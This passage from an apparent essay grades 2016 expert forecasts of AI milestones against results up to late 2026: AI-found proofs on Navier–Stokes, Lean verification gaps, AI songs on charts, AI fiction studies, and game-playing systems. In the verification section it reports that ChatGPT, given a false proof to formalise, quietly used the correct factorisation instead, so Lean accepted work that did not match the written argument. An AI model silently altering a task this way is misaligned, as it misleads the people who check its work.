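On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. Mathematicians have wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Institute's official formulation has four statements, and a proof of any one would count as a solution. Statements A and B are that the flow always stays smooth when there is no outside force. Statements C and D are that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force.

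OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove versions C and D of the problem. The proof describes a swirl of fluid that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up while its total energy stays finite. The terms in the equations grow enormous but cancel each other, so the force needed to sustain the flow stays smooth. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the versions without a force, which remain open. Someone grading the survey can still go by the official wording, but the result is less than many headlines suggested.

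The harder condition is "without more input from humans". OpenAI describes quite a lot of input during the 88 hours that its agents worked, all of it after they had received the problem:

- Staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups, and later moved agents from other Millennium problems to this one.
- They showed the agents a proof that another group had just found for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.
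- They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
- They replaced the model with a further-trained version partway through.

These steps added no mathematics beyond what the agents had produced. But deciding which problem looks promising and which ideas to share is a large part of a research supervisor's job. I would not be surprised if a similar program could have done the sharing, but a strict grader should require that it actually did. The Euler proof may be a clearer example, since about 100 agents found it in about 50 hours and OpenAI mentions no comparable redirection during that run.

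A dispute over credit raises a different doubt about autonomy. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been developing Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's idea that the outside force might be used to make the equations break down. According to Scientific American, they used Anthropic's language models and got a proof for the forced Euler equations on 15 August. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted the effort, but denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The dispute matters a great deal for credit but less for the milestone, since the survey limits the help that people give once the system has the problem, and human mathematicians build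 on each other's ideas too.

### What mathematicians have confirmed

OpenAI published its proof as a 166-page paper with a Lean version that anyone can download and run. Soon after the announcement, Gregory Eyink of Johns Hopkins University told Science News (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*) that he didn't think any person had completely verified the proof. It had passed Lean's check, and many people took that as settling whether it was correct.

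It settles less than they thought. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a Lean check can succeed when the written proof is wrong. One of their examples is the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot quietly used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was sound, but the proof that a person would have read was still wrong.

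They found mismatches in OpenAI's proof as well. At one step the paper undoes a differentiation and has to bound the size of the result. To control m derivatives of the output, the paper claims to need only m + 4 derivatives of the input:

‖N⁻¹F‖ (m derivatives) ≤ C · ‖F‖ (m + 4 derivatives)

The Lean code proves a weaker version of this, with m + 5, because it sums a series differently. A later bound on the fluid's pressure also differs in both its formula and its proof. So the Lean code doesn't verify every step in the paper, and readers have to check the paper as they would any other.

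Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the code establishes the theorem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The milestone requires only one valid proof, so outsiders have confirmed about as much as the survey needs by accepting that the forced version is solved. The written proof has not yet had a full human check.

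On 26 October OpenAI claimed progress on another Millennium problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. A solution must prove that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and that it has no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first half, so the result doesn't count as a solution for the survey. On 10 November a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The committee had checked that the Lean statement matched the problem. It published the roughly one million lines of code but withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand". Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, called the result a very important milestone and guessed that the second half is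 still far off.

### Routinely, autonomously and with its own theorems

The theorem milestone is much harder to judge than the open problem, because a single success doesn't meet it.

Several results from the autumn of 2026 would be good enough for any journal if they are correct. The October announcement also included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, formulated by Christopher Sogge in 1991, which concerns how tightly waves can focus. OpenAI says that this also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Another result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how slow certain computations must be. Hundreds of papers rely on it. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that OpenAI published Lean versions of both the proof and the disproof. It also reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan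 Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, would lead the review of the disproof with Ryan Williams. Until such reviews finish, these results are still company claims, though the Lean versions strongly support them.

It is not yet clear whether AI can routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals. In early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. If only one in twenty were fit for a top journal, that would be about as many papers as the *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the most prestigious journal in the field, prints in a year. Nobody outside OpenAI has determined how many are good enough. Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in late October complained that the laboratories were flooding them with nearly unreadable papers. OpenAI also hasn't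 said how many problems its model failed to solve. In September it set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, and it announced only one solution.

**Autonomously.** The Navier–Stokes run had the human steering described above. How much steering the later results needed is unclear.

AI has done least to meet the condition that it generate the theorems itself. People posed the Navier–Stokes, Kakeya and unit distance problems, and mathematicians cared about the answers long before a machine looked for them. A system can easily invent statements and prove them, but nearly all such statements are dull, and a theorem must also be worth knowing to be published in a top journal. Some of the 722 manuscripts may contain theorems that a model generated and that experts will come to value, but no one has shown this yet.

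On a generous reading, which drops the last condition and accepts a Lean check as sufficient for correctness, the milestone was met in October 2026, nearly forty years before the median forecast of 2066. On a strict reading, it has not been met. A lab could probably build a system that meets the strict reading well before 2066, since proving the theorems looked like the harder part of the task in 2016.

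### The laws of a virtual world

The equations task turned out very differently, partly because it was nearly solved before the survey. In 2009 Schmidt and Lipson at Cornell had a program that worked out laws of motion from recordings of swinging pendulums. In the spring of 2016, Brunton, Proctor and Kutz published a simpler method called SINDy. A user measures how a system changes over time and lists terms that might appear in its equations, such as position, speed and speed squared. The program then looks for the smallest set of terms that reproduces the measured changes. A well-funded lab could surely have added a routine that throws a ball around in a game engine with exact Newtonian physics and feeds the measurements to SINDy. So on a generous reading, the task was feasible when the panel predicted it was ten years away.

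The strict reading requires an agent that chooses its own experiments. Any chatbot can recite Newton's laws without doing an experiment, so NewtonBench, which researchers in Hong Kong released in October 2025, alters the laws. In one of its simulated worlds, gravity might weaken with distance at a different rate than it really does. A language model picks masses, distances and speeds, observes the results, and must submit a formula. The best models recovered most of the laws, but did worse as the laws became more complicated or the measurements noisier.

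That matches the median answer and is years earlier than the aggregate date of 2031. Arguably, a menu of adjustable quantities is too limited to count as a world, and a force law is only part of a full set of differential equations. Respondents may have had something more complex in mind, because the 2023 panel still put the task more than ten years away.

### Decades too late

The Putnam contest is the survey's clearest case of a forecast that was far too late. Other milestones arrived four or five years before their median dates, but of the 2016 milestones that AI has met on a strict reading, only this one came 25 years early. The panel also put the milestones in the wrong order, since it expected AI to handle telephone banking in 2022 and to write a winning Putnam paper in 2051, and AI has done only the second.

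The best defence of the panel is that its 10% dates allowed for surprises, and that a median forecast isn't a guarantee. This is a good defence for theorems. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by mid-2026, and the results that might satisfy a generous grader came a few months later. A 10% forecast isn't necessarily a mistake just because the event happens.

The defence fails for the Putnam contest, where AI succeeded more than five years before the 10% date of mid-2031. One such miss doesn't show poor calibration, since even a well-calibrated panel should see about three of 32 tasks arrive before their 10% dates. But the size of the miss suggests that respondents judged difficulty by how few people can do the task. Difficulty for a machine depends at least as much on whether it can get feedback. AlphaProof learned without a human teacher by attempting millions of formal problems and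 using Lean to check its proofs, and no comparable check exists for a task such as calming an annoyed bank customer.

Other experts' forecasts were also too late. When the Clay Institute announced the Millennium Prizes in 2000, the Fields medallist Alain Connes called the problems "totally inaccessible to computers", according to The Week's *Proof*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had far more evidence to draw on. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year later.

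## Hit songs, imitations of named artists and bestselling novels

A computer can check a mathematical proof, but only listeners and readers can judge a song or a novel. AI Impacts asked the 2016 panel when AI would be able to:

- compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and output the whole song as an audio file
- produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift
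- write a novel or short story good enough to make the *New York Times* best-seller list

Levermore and Asterisk both marked all three as unmet in 2023.

| Task | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance (2016) | Date of the median answer | Median answer in 2022 | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 song | 5, 10, 20 | mid-2026 | 2029 | overdue | on time (November 2026) |
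| Song by a named artist | 5, 10, 20 | mid-2026 | 2027 | overdue | on time (November 2025) |
| Bestselling fiction | 10, 30, 50 | mid-2046 | 2032 | not yet due | not yet due |

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for bestselling fiction moved 14 years earlier, while the dates for the two song milestones moved slightly later. Even in 2016, the half of the panel asked for probabilities within fixed numbers of years gave the Top 40 song only a 27.5% chance within ten years.

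### From a prompt to a finished song

In 2020 OpenAI released Jukebox, which produced songs with singing from lyrics, a genre and the name of an artist. The recordings were noisy, and one minute of music took about nine hours to make. By the spring of 2024 two American start-ups, Suno and Udio, were selling services that made much better recordings. A user types a description, such as a slow country song about a lost dog, and soon gets a recording with words, a tune, instruments and a singer. Users can also supply their own lyrics, ask for more versions and replace the parts they dislike.

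Neither company has published its full method, but Meta described a similar system for instrumental music, MusicGen, in 2023. One network learns to compress recordings into a sequence of codes, with 50 steps per second of sound, and to turn the codes back into sound. Another learns to predict the next codes from the earlier ones and a written description, much as a language model predicts words. The system therefore generates the tune and all the instruments together.

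In April 2023 an anonymous musician called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", which seemed to feature Drake and the Weeknd. Ghostwriter had written and sung the song himself, then used voice-cloning software to reproduce the words, pitch and timing of his performance in voices learned from recordings of each singer. The song spread quickly, and streaming services removed it after Universal, the singers' record company, complained. It imitated both voices convincingly, but it doesn't meet either music milestone because a person composed it.

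### AI recordings on the charts

The US Top 40 usually means the first forty places on the Billboard Hot 100, which combines streams, radio play and sales. No song made mainly by AI seems to have reached it by late 2026, although several have done well on other charts.

AI songs first succeeded on charts that require few sales or cover one genre. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads, according to TRT World's *AI-generated country song tops US digital sales chart*. ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) says that about a thousand sales are enough to appear on that chart. The song's credits name a songwriter, but nobody outside the project knows what he contributed. A song by Xania Monet, an AI singer, reached No. 21 on the Hot Gospel Songs chart in 2025, according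 to Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026). Telisha Jones, a poet, writes Monet's lyrics and uses Suno for the rest. In April 2026 another AI singer, IngaRose, topped the iTunes download chart with "Celebrate Me". None of these results is good evidence of a Top 40 hit, since few people still buy downloads and the gospel chart covers only one genre.

"Rubberz", an imitation of 1980s British pop that the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin released in June 2026, came closest, peaking at No. 58 on the Hot 100. He and his producer denied for weeks that AI had made it. According to Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot 100 Hit* (2026), he posted the song's separate instrument and vocal tracks as proof. Another producer, Medasin, then showed that software can extract such tracks from a finished recording. Treblo, which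 makes a music generator, released a detector that rated the song "very likely" to be Treblo's output.

Fenix Flexin later admitted using AI but said it had nothing to do with the recording process, according to Complex's *Fenix Flexin Does U-Turn, Says He Did Use AI*. The musicians interviewed for POW's *Did Fenix Flexin Make the Song of the Summer—Or Did AI?* (2026) all thought he had used AI but disagreed about how much. The detector's result is fairly strong evidence that Treblo produced a large part of the recording, though it can't show who wrote the words.

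The DJ Josh Fawaz reached No. 2 overall in Australia in 2026 with a dance version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer", according to Digital Trends' *Australia's music charts just banned AI made songs*. AI supplied the vocals and drums, but people wrote the song in the 1980s, so the dance version's success doesn't show that AI can compose a hit.

The best evidence comes from South Korea. On 13 November 2026, "The Adult I Dreamed Of", a rock ballad by a project called Meomuru, reached No. 1 on Melon, the country's largest music streaming platform. It was still there a week later, according to The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026). The two professional songwriters behind Meomuru wrote the lyrics, planned and edited the song, and used Suno for the vocals. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI-generated ballad conquers Melon chart* reports that AI also produced the melody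 and arrangement.

If that second account is right, AI made almost everything except the words. On a generous reading, this meets the Top 40 milestone on time, both by the median answer, which was about five months earlier, and by the aggregate date of autumn 2027. The reading depends on treating a Korean chart as equivalent to an American one, but a song that beats established pop groups for a week in a large market could probably reach No. 40 in the United States.

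The strict reading requires a complete song from the system, but the system did not write the ballad's lyrics. The lyrics seem to have contributed to the ballad's success, especially among listeners in their thirties and forties. A chatbot can write lyrics, but nobody knows whether its lyrics would have worked as well. The milestone is therefore a few months overdue on this reading.

### Why a hit is poor evidence, and so is the lack of one

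The survey asked for a song good enough to reach the Top 40, but many good songs never do. In 2006 the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts published an experiment in which about 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided some participants into eight groups and showed them how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. The same song could do well in one group and badly in another, although the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. An AI song with no promotion and no existing fans could easily miss the Top 40 even if it was as good as the songs there.

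Chart rules can also keep out AI songs. Since August 2026 Australia's official charts have excluded songs in which AI made most of the main creative elements, such as the lead vocals, according to My Modern Met's *Australia Bans Fully AI-Generated Music From Its Official Song Charts* (2026). Charts in the Middle East and North Africa adopted a similar rule that month. It requires a lawful AI service, a recording that is "substantially human-made" and no manipulation of streams, according to Khaleej Times' *Should AI-powered songs rank on music charts?* (2026). The survey milestone requires AI to produce the complete song, so a recording that clearly met it would be ineligible for these charts. If Billboard adopted the same rule, the Hot 100 could no longer show that AI had met the milestone.

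An AI song can also chart for reasons other than its quality. "Rubberz" was by a rapper with an established audience, and it got months of publicity from the argument over how he had made it. Some people probably bought "Walk My Walk" out of curiosity after seeing news coverage of it. This is less of a problem for the Korean ballad. The Korea Times' *AI-assisted songs storm Korean music charts* (2026) reports that many listeners found out only afterwards that the singer was not a person.

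Any AI hit has also been selected from a very large number of songs. Suno's users make about seven million songs a day, according to a company document described in Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026). People choose which versions to release and promote, and the public ignores nearly all of them. One excellent song would be enough for the survey, which doesn't require a system to write hits reliably, but a person would still have chosen that song.

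A better test would be to play the same listeners unreleased AI songs and songs that record companies were about to release, without saying which was which, and ask which they would play again. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Published listening tests mostly measure whether people can recognise AI music, which is more relevant to the milestone about imitating an artist.

### A new song by Taylor Swift

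The best-known listening test is a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries by the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, published in November 2025. Participants heard three tracks, two of them made entirely by AI, and 97% failed to tell which were which. If people had to judge all three tracks correctly, as seems likely, about 88% would have failed by guessing at random. The result still suggests that many people took the AI songs for human ones.

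Figueiredo and colleagues in Brazil ran a more careful experiment in 2025. Participants heard one human song and one that a Suno user had made, and tried to pick out the AI song. They did little better than chance when the researchers paired the songs at random, but were right about two-thirds of the time when the two songs were similar in style. This suggests that a system imitating Taylor Swift would have trouble fooling experienced listeners, who would compare its song with very similar music that they know well.

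Cloned voices have fooled experienced fans. In 2023 a seller persuaded collectors of unreleased music to pay thousands of dollars for songs he claimed were leaked recordings by the singer Frank Ocean. But a person had written the songs, as with the imitation of Drake, so the sale shows only that the cloned voice was convincing.

Music generators could probably have imitated particular artists more closely if their makers had wanted them to. Suno blocks prompts that name an artist. In lawsuits filed in 2024, the major record companies alleged that Suno and Udio had trained on their recordings, and gave examples of output with voices resembling famous singers. The record companies had an interest in finding such examples, and a similar voice alone doesn't make a convincing new song. Still, a task can be feasible even if labs avoid it because of the legal risk.

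On a generous reading, AI met this milestone on time, by November 2025. By then it was clear that ordinary listeners often mistook generated songs for human ones, and voice cloning was already good enough to fool fans. A rich lab could have combined song generation with voice cloning and trained the resulting system on one singer's recordings. On a strict reading, the milestone is a few months overdue, because nobody seems to have tested experienced listeners on a song that a system both wrote and performed as a particular artist.

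### Fiction that readers prefer

The evidence on fiction is better, because researchers have compared AI writing with human writing without telling readers which was which. In a 2024 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, creative-writing experts judged 12 stories from the *New Yorker* and 36 by language models against a list of yes-or-no tests. The models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the *New Yorker* stories.

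In October 2025 Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon reported a very different result. They asked writers trained in graduate creative-writing programmes, and several AI models, to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. The 159 judges, who included creative-writing experts and ordinary readers, chose one passage from each pair without knowing who had written either.

When the researchers only prompted the models, the experts preferred the human passages by odds of about six to one on closeness to the author's style and almost eight to one on quality. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the experts favoured the AI by about eight to one on style and nearly two to one on quality. Fine-tuning and writing cost a median of $81 per author. A leading AI detector flagged 97% of the passages from prompting but only 3% of those from fine-tuning.

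This is strong evidence that AI can write a good page in a known author's style. It's weaker evidence that AI can write a bestseller, because the models competed against trained writers imitating the authors, not the authors themselves. The researchers also told the models what should happen in each passage. A novel is about two hundred times as long as one of these passages, and its author has to keep the plot and characters consistent and interesting throughout.

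Ordinary readers may be easier to please than experts. In 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight very short stories online, half by published authors and half by GPT-5. His readers did no better than chance at telling them apart, and on average they liked the AI stories slightly more. Very short stories also avoid the difficulty of writing at length, although the survey's milestone can be met with a short story.

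Book-length attempts have relied on a lot of human help. Stephen Marche used AI to generate about 95% of the text of *Death of an Author*, a short detective novel from 2023, but he planned the plot, wrote the prompts and chose what to keep. No novel written mainly by AI seems to have reached the *New York Times* bestseller list.

The *New York Times* bestseller list is no better than a music chart at measuring quality. In 2013 J. K. Rowling published a detective novel, *The Cuckoo's Calling*, under the name Robert Galbraith. It sold about 1,500 hardback copies in Britain in its first few months, then became a bestseller within days when a newspaper revealed who had written it. Disclosure tends to hurt an AI author, however. In 16 experiments with about 27,000 participants, Raj, Berg and Seamans found that people rated the same writing about 6% lower when told that AI had produced it. The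 list also excludes e-books sold by only one retailer, including many self-published books on Amazon, where an AI author would most easily start.

The bestselling-novel milestone is not yet due, since the 2016 panel's median answer was mid-2046 and its aggregate date was 2049. A 450-word passage is too different from a novel to stand in for one, and the reader tests on short stories don't show that large numbers of people would buy an AI-written novel. Still, the 2016 date looks too late. In nine years the evidence went from almost nothing to expert readers preferring AI prose, and the main remaining difficulty is sustaining a long book. The 2022 panel's date of 2032 seems much more plausible.

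## Games: poker, StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari, Go and unfamiliar games

In March 2016, two months before the first survey began, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Games were then the most visible area of progress in AI, and the panel expected more successes soon. The two tasks with the earliest median dates, poker and Angry Birds, were both games. AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to:

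- play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker
- beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen"
- play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players
- outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, using no knowledge of any particular game
- outperform human novices on half of Atari games after only 20 minutes of practice
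- defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played
- play a randomly chosen computer game, including difficult ones, about as well as a novice after less than ten minutes of play
- explain the moves of any machine that plays a computer game well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman"

In 2023 Levermore and Alexander both counted only the poker and explanation milestones as met. Levermore concluded that AI had advanced more slowly in games than the panel expected. The table shows the verdicts as of late 2026.

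| Task | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance (2016) | Date of the median answer | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | mid-2019 | on time (July 2019) | on time (July 2019) |
| StarCraft 2 from video | 2, 5, 10 | mid-2021 | overdue | early (October 2019) |
| New Angry Birds levels | 2, 4, 6 | mid-2020 | overdue | overdue |
| All Atari games | 5, 10, 15 | mid-2026 | overdue | early (March 2020) |
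| Half of Atari after 20 minutes | 2, 5, 10 | mid-2021 | overdue | on time (October 2021) |
| Go with a human's number of games | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | end of 2024 | overdue | overdue |
| Any new game in ten minutes | 5, 10, 15 | mid-2026 | overdue | on time (September 2026) |
| Explaining a machine's moves | 5, 10, 15 | mid-2026 | overdue | early (November 2022) |

### Poker

In July 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, of Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, presented Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the kind of poker played in the main event of the World Series of Poker. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself. After a hand, it calculated how much better or worse each other option would have done, then chose the better ones more often in later hands. Eight days of this on a single server produced a rough strategy for the whole game. During a match,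 Pluribus improved on that strategy by searching a few moves ahead.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against 13 professionals, each of whom had won more than a million dollars at poker. Five at a time played against it, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a high rate (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). The standard error was 2.5, so the result was unlikely to be due to chance.

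World Series tables usually seat nine, and players who lose their chips are out, whereas in the Pluribus experiment everyone started each hand with the same number of chips. Katja Grace raised another doubt in *Atari early* (2020), a post about grading the survey, because the World Series includes several kinds of poker. Readers replied that most people would take the question to mean the main event, and that the other kinds would not be much harder for a machine. One thought a program would need another level of improvement to do well at full tables. He also pointed out that programs like Pluribus don't try to exploit weak opponents, and the main event has many.

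These are good reasons to doubt that Pluribus would have been the favourite, but the milestone only requires play good enough to win. The main event has thousands of entrants and involves a lot of luck, and in 2003 an accountant who had qualified online won it. A program that beats strong professionals at the same kind of poker is surely good enough, and its makers could probably have adapted it to tournaments within a year. Alexander reports in Asterisk that all three people who judged the milestones accepted Pluribus as meeting this one.

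The poker milestone was met about a month after the median answer. The aggregate forecast, about four years according to Lubin's *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, was also close. The 2022 panel still placed the task several years in the future.

### StarCraft from a video of the screen

StarCraft 2 is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. DeepMind's AlphaStar came closest to this milestone. DeepMind first trained it to imitate recorded human games, then ran a league in which many versions played one another, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. For the first public version, the league ran for 14 days, and each program played up to 200 years' worth of StarCraft.

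In January 2019 DeepMind showed AlphaStar beating two StarCraft professionals, each by 5–0. Forecasters on Metaculus had thought such a win was six months away. But this version of AlphaStar received information about every visible unit on the map at once, while a human player has to move the camera to see different parts of the map. DeepMind also trained a version that had to use a camera, and one of the two professionals beat it in a live match.

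The final version, from October 2019, had a camera-like view and a limit on how fast it could act. It ranked above 99.8% of players on the game's public server, but some people were still better. In November it won most of its few informal games against Serral, one of the best players in the world, though he was using an unfamiliar computer.

The game's software gave AlphaStar a list of units with the exact type, position and health of each, instead of video. A player looking at a screen has to work these out from small, overlapping pictures. On a strict reading, the milestone is therefore still unmet, and the date by which the median respondent was 90% confident it would be met has passed. On a generous reading, AI met it in October 2019, about 20 months early. Levermore changed his verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining moves two days after publishing them, according to a note in *Scoring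 forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. His final verdict on StarCraft was unmet.

The missing part is probably not hard. A lab can generate unlimited StarCraft videos with the correct list of units for every frame, which is ideal data for training an image-recognition network. DeepMind could then have connected that network to AlphaStar. The combined system would have lost some games because of recognition errors, but a well-funded lab could probably have built it in a year.

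### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, a player fires birds from a catapult at structures of wood, ice and stone to crush the pigs inside. The 2016 panel was more confident about the Angry Birds milestone than about any other. The half that answered the fixed-years question gave AI a 90% chance of reaching it within ten years, according to AI Impacts.

Researchers have held a contest for Angry Birds programs since 2012. The Leader's *In the wild world of Angry Birds, man triumphs over machine* describes the first, in Sydney, where people won. The organiser, Jochen Renz, contrasted the game with chess, which is clearly defined. *AIBIRDS*, the organisers' account of the contest, explains that a chess program can calculate exactly what a move will do, but an Angry Birds program has to predict how a tower will fall, with incomplete information about the blocks' physical properties and a practically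 unlimited choice of shots.

The programs in the contest have to play levels they haven't seen. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (2018) lists the skills that this combines, including computer vision, planning and reasoning under uncertainty. After the programs have played each other, the best of them face human players. People kept winning:

- In 2017 Sebastian Rudolph, a computer scientist in Dresden, got the highest human score. His university joked that he had saved the honour of mankind, in TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*.
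- In 2018 a student team from Bamberg came second among the programs after winning its semi-final by 427,420 points to 281,560. It expected the match against people to be "even tougher", according to University of Bamberg's *BamBirds Flying High*.
- In 2019 the same team won, and University of Bamberg's *BamBirds win AI Birds Challenge!* admitted that beating human champions would still take some time.

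In early 2023 Renz's group published a broader test of physical reasoning based on Angry Birds, and people still did far better than the programs. No later report seems to show a program beating the best players on new levels. The milestone is now more than six years past the median forecast and more than four years past the 90% date. When Alexander graded the survey in 2023, it was the only task that had passed the panel's 90% date without being achieved.

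### All the Atari games, and how much practice they took

Atari games were the standard test for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score more. In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network learned 49 games from the Atari 2600 console this way and did better than a professional tester on about half of them. It did badly on games where the player has to reach several smaller goals before scoring. One was Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes.

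In March 2020 DeepMind announced that Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari benchmark. The last four games to be beaten were Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing. In Montezuma's Revenge a player can wander for a long time before earning any points. In Skiing the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of a run, so it's hard to tell which turn was the mistake. Agent57 learned a range of strategies, from seeking out unfamiliar situations to only pursuing points. Another part of the program learned which strategies were working in each game.

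The milestone's wording is "all Atari games", and there are hundreds. Grace argued in *Atari early* that Agent57's success probably carries over to the others, because in 2012 researchers had picked 50 of its test games at random from a list of 123 suitable ones. If six of the 123 had been too hard for Agent57, a random 50 would have had only about a 4% chance of including none of them. Grace noted that this argument may be weaker because researchers had spent eight years developing methods on these particular games. She thought a lab could close any remaining gap within a year.

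Her argument is convincing, so the generous reading is better. That reading puts the milestone in March 2020, more than six years before the median answer and about five years before the aggregate date. On a strict reading, the milestone is still unmet because nobody has tested a program on every game, and it has been overdue since the summer of 2026. AI Impacts seems to have noticed some of the progress. According to the 2016 task description, games like Frostbite "have posed problems" for deep Q-networks. In the version Grace and colleagues used in 2022 and 2023, the games "initially posed problems".

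The milestone doesn't limit practice, and Agent57 needed an enormous amount. How much practice a system needs to reach a given level is called its sample efficiency, and several of the panel's game milestones depend on it. The Atari console shows 60 frames a second, so frame counts are easy to convert into playing time.

| System or limit | Practice on one game | Time at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
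| Deep Q-network (2015) | 200 million frames | 38 days |
| Agent57 (2020), hardest game | nearly 80 billion frames | over 40 years |
| MEME, DeepMind's successor to Agent57 (2022), hardest game | 390 million frames | 75 days |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 400,000 frames | just under 2 hours |
| Limit in the survey's "half of Atari" task | 72,000 frames | 20 minutes |

People need so little practice partly because they already have a lot of knowledge that a program starting from nothing lacks. In 2018 researchers at Berkeley made a simple game with ladders, spikes and a key, and people usually finished it within a couple of minutes. When the researchers replaced the pictures with meaningless patterns but kept the rules, people took around 20 minutes.

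### Half of the games after 20 minutes

EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Berkeley published in October 2021, came close to the survey's limit. The program learns to predict what will happen after each action, then uses those predictions to try out sequences of actions and plan. DeepMind's earlier MuZero did the same, but learned mainly from the score, which may not change for hundreds of frames. EfficientZero also checks its prediction of the next situation against the next screen, so it can learn from every frame, even when it earns no points.

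Researchers compare results across games with a normalised score:

(program's score − random player's score) / (tester's score − random player's score)

A result of 100% means the program matched the professional tester. On a set of 26 games, EfficientZero's median result after two hours of play was 109%, so it beat the tester on at least half of them.

This test was harder than the survey's task because the professional testers had practised for about two hours, and a novice would presumably score lower. It was easier because EfficientZero had almost six times as much practice as the survey allows, and because researchers had picked 26 games that earlier programs could already learn. The usual collection has 57 games. If EfficientZero had failed on all the others, it would have beaten the tester on only about a quarter of the 57.

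On a generous reading, EfficientZero met the milestone on time, about five months after the median answer and before the aggregate date of early 2023. On a strict reading, the milestone is overdue, even by the 90% date. Later programs scored higher, but most still used two hours of play because the benchmark sets that limit. Nobody seems to have compared a program with novices after 20 minutes.

### Go with a human's number of games

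The Go task has the strictest limit on practice. AI Impacts told respondents that Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo about 100 million, or 2,000 times as many. Before playing itself, AlphaGo had already studied about 160,000 games between strong amateurs, three times the 50,000 or so that the task allows.

The gap then shrank quickly. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. In 2019 David Wu released KataGo, which reached a similar or higher level after about 4.2 million games on fewer than 30 graphics chips. One of Wu's improvements was to have the network predict who would own each of the board's 361 points at the end, as well as who would win. The program learns much more from each game this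 way than it would from the winner alone.

That is still more than 80 times what a professional plays. A program also examines hundreds of continuations before each move, so it evaluates far more positions than it plays, although human players look ahead too. No published program seems to have beaten top players after 50,000 games of training. On both readings the milestone is overdue, since the median forecast was late 2024.

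The aggregate forecast put this milestone in 2034, so it is not yet due. The half of the panel who gave the median answer or an earlier one were probably too optimistic. A computer can easily play millions of games, so researchers had little reason to use fewer, and progress on this exact task has been slow as a result.

### An unfamiliar game in ten minutes

The random-game milestone sets a low standard of play, because a novice is usually bad at a game after ten minutes. It is still difficult because the system could be given any game, though the survey allows it to train on other games.

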